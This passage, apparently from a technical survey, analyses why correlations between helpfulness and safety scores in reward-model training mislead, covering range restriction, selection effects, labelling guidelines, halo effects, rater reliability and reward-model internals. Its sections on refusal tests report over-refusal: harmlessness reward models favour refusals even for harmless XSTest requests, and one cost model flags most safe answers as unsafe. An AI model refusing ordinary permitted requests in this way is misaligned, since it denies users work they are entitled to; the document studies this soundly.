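Halving the spread of safety scores changes a correlation of $r = -0.5$ to about −0.28. The conflict between the two scores then looks weaker, although a one-point gain in safety still comes with the same average drop in helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues' plots show how much the range can narrow. They gave the same evaluation prompts to Alpaca-7B and to the three models they trained from it in successive rounds, then scored all the answers with the same reward model and cost model. Alpaca-7B's answers were spread almost evenly on both sides of zero cost. After training, most answers were on the safe side. Annotators judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. A yes-or-no label that is "yes" for a share $p$ of answers has variance $p(1-p)$, so the variance of the harm label fell about tenfold, from 0.249 to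 0.024.

The plots have no correlation coefficients. They also contain only one answer per prompt from each model, so readers can't use them to separate the within-prompt correlation from the effect of the prompts.

An even narrower range appears in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), which studies training on several objectives at once. The average harmlessness score was 0.999 out of 1 before training, so the standard deviation can be at most about 0.03, and a few low-scoring answers would largely determine any correlation. The score came from a classifier for toxic language, which doesn't measure whether an answer complies with a dangerous request. Polite instructions for a crime could therefore count as harmless.

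Wang and colleagues report a similar change in human ratings. From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, the standard deviation of the coherence ratings fell from 0.77 to 0.65, and their correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. They attribute this to stronger models, whose answers are nearly always coherent. The formula above predicts a fall to 0.57, about half of the change. The rest has other causes, as the helpfulness ratings became more spread out for reasons unrelated to coherence.

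### Selecting answers by their total score

Developers often keep only the best answers, which can create a negative correlation where there was none. This may have happened with the ten strong reward models that Zhou and colleagues ranked. The effect is called Berkson's paradox, after a Mayo Clinic statistician who identified it in the 1940s (*Taming Entanglement*, 2025).

*Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) shows that selection can change the correlation between variables even when the variable used for selection is related to them only by logic or arithmetic, with no causal link. A total score is one such variable because it is the sum of the helpfulness and safety scores.

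Suppose the two scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and a developer keeps the 30% of answers with the highest total. Selection reduces the variance of the total to about 0.26 of its original value but leaves the variance of the difference between the scores unchanged. The correlation among the kept answers is

$$\frac{0.26 - 1}{0.26 + 1} \approx -0.58.$$

Even if the two scores had a correlation of +0.5 before selection, the kept answers would have one of about −0.12.

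Selecting answers can also make the correlation too high. In one of their training methods, Wang and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt, scored them with a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair. If a developer did the same with the sum of two independent scores for helpfulness and safety, the correlation would be about −0.49 among the best answers alone. Among the best and worst answers together, it would be about +0.46, because the best tend to be high on both scores and the worst low on both.

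*Rewards-in-Context* (2024), a method for training one policy on several rewards, filters newly generated answers with a threshold at the 0.7 quantile of each reward. If an answer has to pass both thresholds, scores that were independent before filtering stay independent, because passing one threshold gives no information about the other score. Filtering still narrows the range of each score.

Prompt offsets also affect selection if the developer picks the best answers across all prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted prompt averages on HelpSteer, which replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers, depending on the reward model. Two reward models that agree on every preference pair can therefore select quite different sets of answers, with different correlations.

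### What to report with a correlation

A correlation between safety and helpfulness scores is hard to interpret without four pieces of information.

- **The prompts.** The share of harmful prompts matters, as does the type of harm. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models ranked in much the same order on different helpfulness tasks, but that their rankings on different types of harm were only weakly related. A correlation measured on requests for specialised advice may not hold for privacy.
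- **The source of the answers.** This means the model that wrote them, how many there are for each prompt, roughly how many are refusals, and whether anyone selected them by score.
- **Pooled or within-prompt.** To compute a within-prompt correlation, one can subtract each prompt's average from both scores, which removes the offsets, and then correlate what is left. This requires at least two answers per prompt. Some comparisons use neither kind of correlation. *RED* (2024), which proposes a way to divide a reward among the words of an answer, compares whole training methods and finds that those with higher reward scores also tend to have higher cost scores.
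- **The sign convention.** *RED* scores harm as a cost, so its positive relation is evidence of a conflict.

A complete statement of the correlation can be short, for example: "The within-prompt Spearman correlation between helpfulness and safety (higher is safer) was −0.4. We sampled 16 answers per prompt from the untrained policy, without filtering, for 500 ordinary and 500 red-teaming prompts, and 30% of the answers were refusals."

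## Correlation in human judgements and preference labels

Reward models learn from human judgements, so their safety and helpfulness scores may be correlated simply because the labels were. Fixing the sample and comparing only answers to the same prompt does not remove a correlation that comes from the raters' judgements.

The correlation between human ratings of safety and helpfulness is partly real, because some answers are both safe and helpful, while others achieve one at the expense of the other. It also depends on the rating instructions, which define what counts as helpful or harmful. The rest is rater error. A rater who likes an answer overall may score it higher on both criteria, which psychologists call the halo effect. This only distorts the labels, whereas developers want a reward model to learn the real relation. They should also choose the definitions in the instructions deliberately.

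### Relations in the answers

Wang and colleagues' guidelines for HelpSteer2 include an example in which the safety and helpfulness ratings agree. A user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer lists moisturiser, mild soap and over-the-counter creams, and is rated 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and a pass for safety. Another calls eczema a sign of a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance, and is rated 1 for helpfulness and a fail for safety.

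When a request is itself harmful, such as the one about becoming a serial killer, the helpfulness and safety criteria conflict. A reward model that learns either of these relations has learned a real pattern in the answers.

### What counts as helpful, and what counts as harmful

For harmful requests, the relation between safety and helpfulness scores depends on whether complying with the request counts as helpful. The hypothetical ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are for three answers to a request for help with a burglary.

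| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness, if doing the task counts | Helpfulness, if only the user's legitimate interests count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal that explains the legal risks and suggests sources of financial help | 5 | 2 | 4 |

For the same answers and safety ratings, safety correlates with helpfulness at −0.88 under one definition of helpfulness and at +0.89 under the other.

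Ji and colleagues chose a definition of helpfulness that conflicts with safety. Their guide asks raters to ignore law and morality when they rank helpfulness, because "what is important is to get the job done". When a user asks for a crime plan, the more detailed and practicable answer ranks higher. Each label therefore covers a single criterion, and developers can settle the trade-off later, but the definition also guarantees some negative correlation between helpfulness and safety labels on any set of harmful requests.

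The same guide excludes correctness from helpfulness. Raters judge only whether the answer responds to the question and gives the user what they wanted. False statements count against an answer's safety only if they concern personal safety, law or morality. Under this guide, the bad advice in the rice example would still lose on safety, but it might rank just as high on helpfulness, since it answers the question just as directly. The two criteria would then largely stop agreeing on that pair.

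A broad definition of harm can create further conflicts. Ji and colleagues' raters had to mark strong opinions on controversial topics as unsafe, and to expect the model to refuse any request for a private person's contact details, even from a relative. In these cases, an answer that does what the user asked is unsafe by definition, although another team might consider it harmless.

Under one of their rules, however, a bare refusal is safe, but a refusal that adds advice, facts or legal guidance counts as safer. These additions can also make an answer more helpful, so the safety and helpfulness rankings should tend to agree among safe answers.

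### Two-stage annotation in BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues first had raters judge whether each answer was safe and rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in a single stage. Raters and researchers disagreed so often about what made an answer harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. They disagreed most about how far an answer's correctness should affect its harmlessness, and about sensitive topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana.

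The team then split the rating into two stages. In the first, a rater checks a question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and labels it "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second, a rater sees one prompt with several answers and their safety labels, and ranks the answers once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. The change raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

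The harmlessness ranking must place every safe answer above every unsafe one. When a pair has one of each, the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences therefore agree only if the safe answer is also the more helpful one. When both answers are safe, the rule about advice makes agreement more likely. When both are unsafe, the more detailed answer is often both more helpful and more harmful, which makes conflict more likely.

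The table uses hypothetical figures to show how these tendencies could cancel out. The last column is the share of pairs on which the criteria agree minus the share on which they disagree.

| Type of pair | Share of all pairs | Both criteria favour the same answer | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe, one unsafe | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| Both safe | 25% | 80% | +0.6 |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 30% | −0.4 |

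The weighted average is 0 + 0.15 − 0.14 = +0.01, so the labels appear unrelated overall even though they are clearly related in two of the three groups. An even split for the mixed pairs is plausible because the BeaverTails helpfulness reward differed little between safe and unsafe answers. If the safe answer were more helpful in only 30% of mixed pairs, the average would fall to −0.15.

The larger version of BeaverTails averages 3.34 annotations per answer, from different raters. Raters agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, on the helpfulness preference 62.39% of the time and on the harmlessness preference 60.91% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement on a preference between two answers.

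The 60.91% agreement rate for harmlessness is surprisingly low. Two raters who start from the same safety labels must agree on every mixed pair (one safe response and one unsafe). If only a fifth of the pairs were mixed, such raters would have agreed on only about 51% of the others, barely better than guessing. More likely, raters often worked from different safety labels, since they disagreed on nearly one label in five.

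Agreement was higher in the quality checks. Reviewers inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the annotations. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. But two raters who each matched the researchers' own choices on 90% of pairs would match each other on at least 80%, far more than the 61–62% observed for preferences. The reviewers were probably checking whether a ranking was acceptable, which is an easier test than independently producing the same ranking.

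### Separate labels and a single label

Dai and colleagues tested whether separate criteria make raters more consistent. They had raters relabel the answers from their first round of training with one overall preference that covered both helpfulness and safety. Raters agreed on 61.65% of these labels, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The share of labels that researchers approved also fell, from at least 90% with separate criteria to below 80%.

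An overall preference requires each rater to decide how much safety matters relative to helpfulness. Two raters who agree on both criteria can still choose different answers when the criteria conflict. A rough calculation shows how much conflict this would take. Suppose raters agree on the overall preference 67.8% of the time when the criteria favour the same answer, which is the average of the two separate rates, and only 50% of the time when the criteria conflict. If $c$ is the share of pairs in conflict, then

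$$67.8\%\,(1-c) + 50\%\,c = 61.65\%,$$

which gives $c \approx 35\%$. So the gap is about what one would expect if the criteria conflicted on a third of the pairs. But the single-label task may also have been harder for other reasons, such as vaguer instructions, and in that case there would be less conflict.

Higher agreement doesn't show that raters judged the criteria separately. If every rater ranked the answers by overall quality and used that ranking for both criteria, agreement could be high on each even though the labels contained only one judgement. Dai and colleagues learned in early discussions that crowdworkers might struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the difference between the rankings.

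Their successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), makes the comparison easier to repeat because it includes separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, as well as overall preferences, for the same pairs of answers. Researchers can use these labels to count how often the more helpful answer is also the safer one, and to see which criterion the overall preference follows when the two differ. A team of 28 annotators worked with an AI system, which the researchers credit with making the labels more consistent. If the AI system was biased, however, it could have increased agreement among the annotators without making their labels more accurate.

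### The halo effect and near-duplicate ratings

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. He had noticed that when officers rated soldiers on qualities as different as physique and intelligence, the ratings correlated more highly than he thought plausible. He concluded that the officers' general impression of each soldier was influencing every rating.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot's answers. A fluent, polite and well-organised answer may seem safer than it is, and a rude one may seem less useful than it is. These effects are shared error because they move the safety and helpfulness ratings in the same direction, which adds a positive correlation between them.

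Ratings of supposedly distinct qualities can be almost interchangeable. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and its successor HelpSteer2, raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each rating with helpfulness. Its last column shows how closely HelpSteer2's raters agreed with each other, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

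| Rating | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

In HelpSteer, the four other ratings together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89%.

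The HelpSteer2 guidelines asked raters to mark safety as pass or fail, but the published ratings don't include those marks, so the dataset can't show how safety and helpfulness relate. It can only show that two ratings with different names may differ very little.

The 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness is partly real, since a wrong answer is seldom useful. It also comes partly from the definitions. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and count completeness as part of correctness, so a missing detail can lower both scores. Raters also scored every quality of an answer together, which makes a halo effect more likely.

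The team's data cleaning provides evidence that errors in helpfulness and correctness ratings are related. The last cleaning step removed about 10% of the samples, those in which raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, regardless of the other ratings. As expected, agreement on helpfulness rose, from 0.706 to 0.791. Agreement on correctness rose almost as much, from 0.715 to 0.793, while agreement on complexity and verbosity hardly changed. Raters who disagreed about an answer's helpfulness had evidently also disagreed about its correctness. This could be a halo effect, or ambiguous prompts could have led raters to different readings and so to different scores on both.

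### How errors change the correlation

To see what errors do, write each rating as a true value plus an error, $H = T_H + E_H$ for helpfulness and $S = T_S + E_S$ for safety. The true value is the average rating that the answer would get from a very large group of raters. Reliability is the share of a rating's variance that comes from the true value:

$$r_H = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T_H)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}, \qquad r_S = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T_S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}.$$

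If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the covariance of the ratings is the covariance of the true values plus the covariance of the errors. Dividing by the standard deviations of the ratings gives

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_H\, r_S} + \rho_{\text{error}}\sqrt{(1-r_H)(1-r_S)}.$$

The first term is the true correlation reduced by noise, an effect called attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904. The second term is the contribution of related errors.

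Suppose both ratings have a reliability of 0.6. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the errors are independent, the observed correlation is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.4 = 0.3.$$

If the true correlation is zero but the errors correlate at 0.5, it is

$$0 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2.$$

Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{r_H r_S}$, which is 0.6 here. In the first case, it recovers the true value of 0.5. In the second, it turns 0.2 into 0.33, which is further from the true value.

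The table extends the example to other values, still with reliabilities of 0.6.

| True correlation | Errors independent | Errors correlate at 0.25 | Errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.50 |

A strong halo effect makes a real conflict look weak. It can also cancel out attenuation, as in the bottom right cell, where the observed correlation equals the true one by coincidence.

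### The reliability of actual labels

Reliability can be estimated from how well raters agree. When two people rate the same answers independently, their ratings share only the true values, so the correlation between the ratings is the reliability of one person's rating. For preferences, this correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. A similar calculation for the BeaverTails safety label has to allow for the 55% of answers labelled unsafe, because two raters guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time.

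| Label | Agreement between raters | Approximate reliability |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, safety label | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness preference | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness preference | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| Dai and colleagues, helpfulness preference | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues, safety preference | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Dai and colleagues, single overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |

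These reliabilities are low. With the BeaverTails figures for preferences, the formula's weights are about 0.23 for the true correlation and 0.77 for the error correlation. If the errors were independent, a perfect correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness would appear as only 0.23, and a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as −0.12. An error correlation of 0.15 would be enough to cancel the latter.

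The accuracy of reward models provides a check on these agreement rates. If two raters agree on a share $a$ of pairs, even a perfect predictor can match one rater's choices on at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2a-1}$ of them. An agreement rate of 62.39% gives a ceiling of about 75%, but the helpfulness model trained on the smaller, first version of BeaverTails reached 78%. Dai and colleagues' rate of 69.00% gives a ceiling of about 81%, which is consistent with that result. The raters who labelled the first version were therefore probably more consistent than those who labelled the larger one.

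A high agreement rate can also be misleading. Ji and colleagues found that people, GPT-4 and their own moderation model disagreed about safety more often on answers from Alpaca, a poorly aligned model, than on answers from better-aligned models. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety ratings are more reliable for well-aligned models. If 97.5% of answers are safe, two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree about 95% of the time, even though their reliability is zero.

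Averaging several raters reduces the error. If one rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ independent ratings has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.25, averaging the scores of three raters raises it to 0.50, and averaging ten raises it to 0.77. But when the same people rate both criteria, averaging reduces the weight of their errors in the formula but not the correlation between those errors.

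The formula also constrains the true and error correlations behind the near-duplicate helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2. If the kappas are treated as reliabilities, a single rating of either quality has a reliability of about 0.79, and an average of three has about 0.92. With independent errors, the observed correlation could therefore not exceed 0.92, but the published figure is 0.943. The errors must be positively correlated, at 0.29 or more if the figure comes from averages of three raters, and more strongly if it comes from single ratings. The true correlation must also be high, since it would have to be about 0.94 for averages or 0.93 for single ratings even if the errors were perfectly correlated. The halo effect or something similar is therefore present, but raters also treated the two qualities as almost the same.

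A comparable calculation for safety and helpfulness isn't possible from these published figures. It requires the correlation between the two labels as well as their reliabilities, and that correlation can't be derived from rater agreement alone.

Raters may disagree because one was careless or because they have different values, so treating disagreement as error is an assumption. Suppose half of the raters think frank advice about cannabis is harmless and the other half think it is dangerous. The first group may rate the most informative answer as both the safest and the most helpful, while the second may rate it as helpful but unsafe. Even if each group were perfectly consistent, the pooled labels would have low reliability, and their correlation between safety and helpfulness would describe neither group.

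The available datasets are poorly suited to detecting cultural differences in these judgements. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 70 crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, and all of HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators were based in the United States. High agreement within such a group may not extend to users elsewhere.

### Having different raters judge each criterion

The simplest way to remove a halo effect is to have one person rate an answer's helpfulness and a different person rate its safety. One person's impression of the answer then doesn't affect the other's rating, so the individual errors are independent and the second term of the formula becomes zero. In the example with a true correlation of zero and errors correlated at 0.5, the observed correlation would fall from 0.2 to zero.

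Researchers can also measure the halo effect if two people rate every answer on both criteria. Call them A and B, and suppose the correlations are as follows:

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A's helpfulness and B's helpfulness | 0.60 |
| A's safety and B's safety | 0.60 |
| A's helpfulness and A's safety | 0.40 |
| A's helpfulness and B's safety | 0.30 |

The first two rows give the reliabilities. The last row contains no shared error from either individual, so dividing its value by 0.6 gives a true correlation of 0.5. The gap of 0.10 between the last two rows is the contribution of shared error, and dividing it by 0.4 gives an error correlation of 0.25.

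This test needs no new labels if a dataset has several raters per answer and keeps their individual ratings. Averages aren't enough, because averaging over raters A and B mixes the same-rater and different-rater correlations. BeaverTails and HelpSteer2 both collected several ratings per answer, although HelpSteer2 would only allow the test for qualities such as correctness.

Correcting a correlation for low reliability makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 independent preference pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03. The correction for the BeaverTails preferences would divide this by 0.23, increasing it to about 0.14. Researchers would need many thousands of pairs, or several raters for each criterion, to detect a modest conflict between safety and helpfulness.

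The raters must also work without seeing each other's judgements. In BeaverTails, the second-stage rater sees the safety label while ranking helpfulness, and an "unsafe" label might make an answer look less helpful. Using a different person for each stage would therefore not be enough.

Different raters can still share a bias. If most people find long answers both safer and more helpful than they are, one rater's helpfulness rating and another's safety rating will both rise with length. The bias also makes the raters agree with each other, so the calculation counts it as part of the true value. Detecting the bias requires outside evidence, such as expert checks or a comparison of answers that differ only in length.

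The same applies when a language model does the rating. For some of their evaluations, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 judge harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail in a single prompt, with an instruction to prioritise harmlessness. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt would stop one answer from influencing the next, but any preference built into the model would still affect all the ratings. Using one model for helpfulness and another, from a different developer, for safety would be closer to having different raters.

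## What the reward model adds to the correlation

Even with error-free labels and a fixed sample, the safety and helpfulness scores could correlate more or less strongly than the judgements they estimate. A reward model usually learns only some of the features that raters judged an answer on, and it may add a few that no rater considered.

### Learning part of a judgement

Let the helpfulness judgement of an answer be $J_H = F + U_H$ and the safety judgement be $J_S = F + U_S$. The feature $F$, such as factual accuracy, affects both judgements, while $U_H$ affects only helpfulness and $U_S$ only safety. If the three features are independent and each has variance 1, both judgements have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5.

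If we train one reward model on each judgement and both learn only $F$, their scores are identical and correlate at 1.

The models' accuracy would not reveal the problem. Each score correlates with its own judgement at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. For normally distributed features, a score that correlates at $r$ with a judgement picks the preferred answer in a share

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

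of pairs, which is 75% here. Tanwar and Atanasova report 69% to 75% on held-out pairs for their specialised reward models. So two reward models of ordinary accuracy could be giving the same score under two names.

The models can also learn both features in the wrong proportions. The table gives the result for scores of the form $aF + bU$.

| Weight on the common feature | Weight on the criterion's own feature | Accuracy of each model | Score correlation |
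|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 90% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 0.00 |

The second and fourth rows have the same accuracy, but one pair of scores correlates at 0.8 and the other at 0.2.

A reward model may also use a feature $V$ that neither judgement contains. If $V$ has variance 1 and is added to both complete judgements, the correlation between the scores rises from 0.5 to 2/3. If $V$ is instead added to one and subtracted from the other, the correlation falls from 0.5 to zero.

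### Refusals, length and alarming words

Refusal wording is the best-documented feature of this kind. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their 54 small reward models, 18 of each type, on pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies. In most tests, the request is harmful and the refusal is the right choice. XSTest, a set of prompts that checks for excessive caution, also includes harmless requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, and the right choice for those is to answer.

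| Test and right choice | Harmlessness-only models | Helpfulness-only models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests: refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests: refuse | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, harmful requests: refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, harmless requests: answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness-only models almost always chose the refusal, whether or not the request was harmful, while the helpfulness-only models nearly always chose the other answer. If one model is right on a share $a$ of pairs and another on a share $b$, they must disagree on at least $|a-b|$ of them. The two types therefore disagreed on at least 80% of the pairs in every row, and on at least 95% of the dangerous requests. On a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to +1 (complete agreement), their agreement was −0.61 or lower in every row.

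For the harmless requests, a careful rater would see little conflict between the criteria, because answering is more useful and no less safe, but the models' scores still conflict. Both types of model seem to score answers largely by whether they refuse, with safety models scoring refusals higher and helpfulness models scoring them lower. Anthropic's data encourage this, since the harmlessness pairs come from red-teaming conversations in which raters often preferred an answer just because it was evasive.

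Length may work in the same way. RewardBench, a public test suite for reward models, includes two AlpacaEval tests in which the better answer comes from a much stronger model and is usually far longer. The helpfulness-only models picked it 87% and 96% of the time, and the harmlessness-only models 18% and 16%. In a third AlpacaEval test, which pairs answers of similar length, the helpfulness-only models picked the better answer 79% of the time and the harmlessness-only models 38%, a gap of about 42 points instead of 70 to 80.

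The three tests also use different language models, so length isn't the only difference between them. But a length penalty would be unsurprising in a model that learned harmlessness from short refusals. Length would push the correlation up if it raised both scores, but in these models it seems to have raised one and lowered the other.

A cost model may also score text as unsafe because it contains alarming words, regardless of context. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the cost model built by Dai and colleagues for this. In one example, a user writing a novel asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply is that nobody can do it without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80 and classed it as unsafe. It also gave 0.70, an unsafe score, to a refusal that described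 social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". The cost model that Pandit and colleagues propose scored the two replies 0.05 and 0.35 and classed both as safe.

Of 1,000 answers written by the Safe RLHF policy, the older cost model classed 94 as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of those. The rival model classed 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The older model therefore flagged at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. On XSTest's 450 prompts, the older model gave the right verdict on 18 answers to harmless requests and 14 refusals of harmful ones. The corresponding human figures were 221 and 179.

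These numbers look too extreme for keywords alone. A cost model that rejects nearly everything, including refusals, may have its zero line in the wrong place for these prompts, although in Dai and colleagues' tests it usually put answers on the correct side. A misplaced zero line, like a prompt offset, leaves the within-prompt correlation unchanged, whereas a reaction to the words of the answer can alter it. Researchers could isolate that reaction by replacing an alarming word with a neutral one and scoring the answer again. The published examples are consistent with a keyword effect, but they come from a team arguing for its own model, which it trained on 2,500 labelled examples that included sensitive terms in safe contexts.

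If the effect is real, it could move the correlation in either direction. A full, harmless explanation of a sensitive topic would get a high helpfulness score and an unfairly low safety score, which would lower the correlation. Meta's answer about Ponzi schemes may be an example. A refusal that names the danger would score low on both, which would raise the correlation.

Pandit and colleagues also object to the ranking part of the cost model's loss. With $k$ answers to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so five answers give ten ranking terms and five classification terms. They argue that the ranking can then push a safe answer into the unsafe range merely because it is slightly worse than other safe answers. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes two classification terms for every comparison. Suppose a safe answer has a cost of exactly zero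 and ranks as more harmful than every alternative. In each comparison, its label pushes the cost down with strength 0.5, and the ranking pushes it up with a strength below 0.5 as long as the other answer's cost is lower. The net push is downwards, so the objection holds only for a loss that counts each label once.

### Shared neurons, opposing scores

The refusal tests compare reward models that started from the same backbones. Two such models might share much of their internal structure and therefore give similar scores. Tanwar and Atanasova examined the internals of their models to see how much is shared and what the shared parts do.

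They first measured how much of the specialised models' ability survives in a mixed-objective model. Let $C_H$ and $C_S$ be the test items that the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models get right, and $C_{HS}$ those that the mixed model gets right. Behavioural retention is

$$\frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. These averages are low, since random guessing would give 0.50 on tests with two answers. Results varied widely by test, with retention of 0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval test and 0.87 on offensive requests, but only about 0.24 on two adversarial tests from LLMBar, which pair a correct answer with one that looks better than it is.

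On one of those LLMBar tests, the harmlessness-only models were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%. The mixed score behaves like a helpfulness score on this test and mostly like a safety score on offensive requests. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. The harmlessness-only models may also do well because they prefer whatever the helpfulness-only models reject. The accuracies of these two kinds of model add up to 98%, close to the 100% that exact opposites would give. They also add up to 97% on XSTest's harmless requests and 105% on the easy AlpacaEval test, where the harmlessness-only models usually chose the much worse answer.

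Larger mixed models built on SmolLM2 did better on harmlessness tests, averaging 51% with 135 million parameters, 63% with 360 million and 72% with 1.7 billion. Those built on the older GPT-2 family showed no such trend.

Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons that matter for each objective by taking the top tenth by average activation on that objective's data. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models overlapped by about 50%. Random sets with the same share of neurons from each layer as the selected sets overlapped by 30%, whereas two random tenths of all neurons would overlap by only about 5%. The layer-matched figure is higher because the selected neurons are concentrated in the later layers.

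The comparison with chance doesn't account for both models starting from the same pretrained weights. A neuron that was highly active before reward training will probably still be highly active afterwards, so much of the extra overlap may come from the pretrained backbone rather than from either set of labels. Running the same selection on the backbone before reward training would show how much.

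Next, Tanwar and Atanasova ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly improved it on helpfulness tests. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

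The mirrored changes may have a simpler cause, since damage to any model tends to move its accuracy towards guessing, which lowers high scores and raises low ones. The harmlessness-only models' accuracy went from 5.8% to 33% on XSTest's harmless requests and from 98.7% to 71% on its harmful ones. Across the eight harmlessness tests, all sixteen accuracies for the two types of specialised model moved closer to the level of guessing. So the ablations show that these neurons matter, but they are weak evidence that the neurons suppress the opposing objective.

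Ablation in the mixed models separates the shared neurons from the rest.

| Neurons switched off in the mixed models | Change on harmlessness tests (points) | Change on helpfulness tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

At 50% overlap, the shared set is about twice the size of either of the others. This difference in size could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

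The last experiment bears most directly on the correlation. It used activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another to see how the output changes. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness-only model and then from the harmlessness-only model. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

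Copying the shared neurons gave an average of −0.50 on harmlessness tests, which means three opposite movements for every matching one if there were no zeros. Copying random neurons gave +0.375. On helpfulness tests the averages were −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones, both close to zero. The shared neurons therefore seem to affect the two objectives in opposite ways on safety questions, with little evidence that they do so elsewhere. However, the random baseline is unstable. On the same harmlessness tests, it was 0.00 in a parallel experiment on neurons that belong to only one objective.

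The two specialised types of reward model shared about half of their most active neurons, yet their scores on refusal tests were nearly opposite. Reward models can therefore share many neurons without their scores agreeing.

### Two scores from one representation

The algebra of a model with two heads leads to the same conclusion. The backbone turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers $h$, its representation. Each head multiplies $h$ by its own weights, which gives the helpfulness score $w_H^\top h$ and the safety score $w_S^\top h$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$ over the sample, the score correlation is

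$$\rho = \frac{w_H^\top \Sigma\, w_S}{\sqrt{w_H^\top \Sigma\, w_H}\;\sqrt{w_S^\top \Sigma\, w_S}}.$$

The two heads share everything except their weights, and the correlation can still take any value. If $w_S = -w_H$, it is −1.

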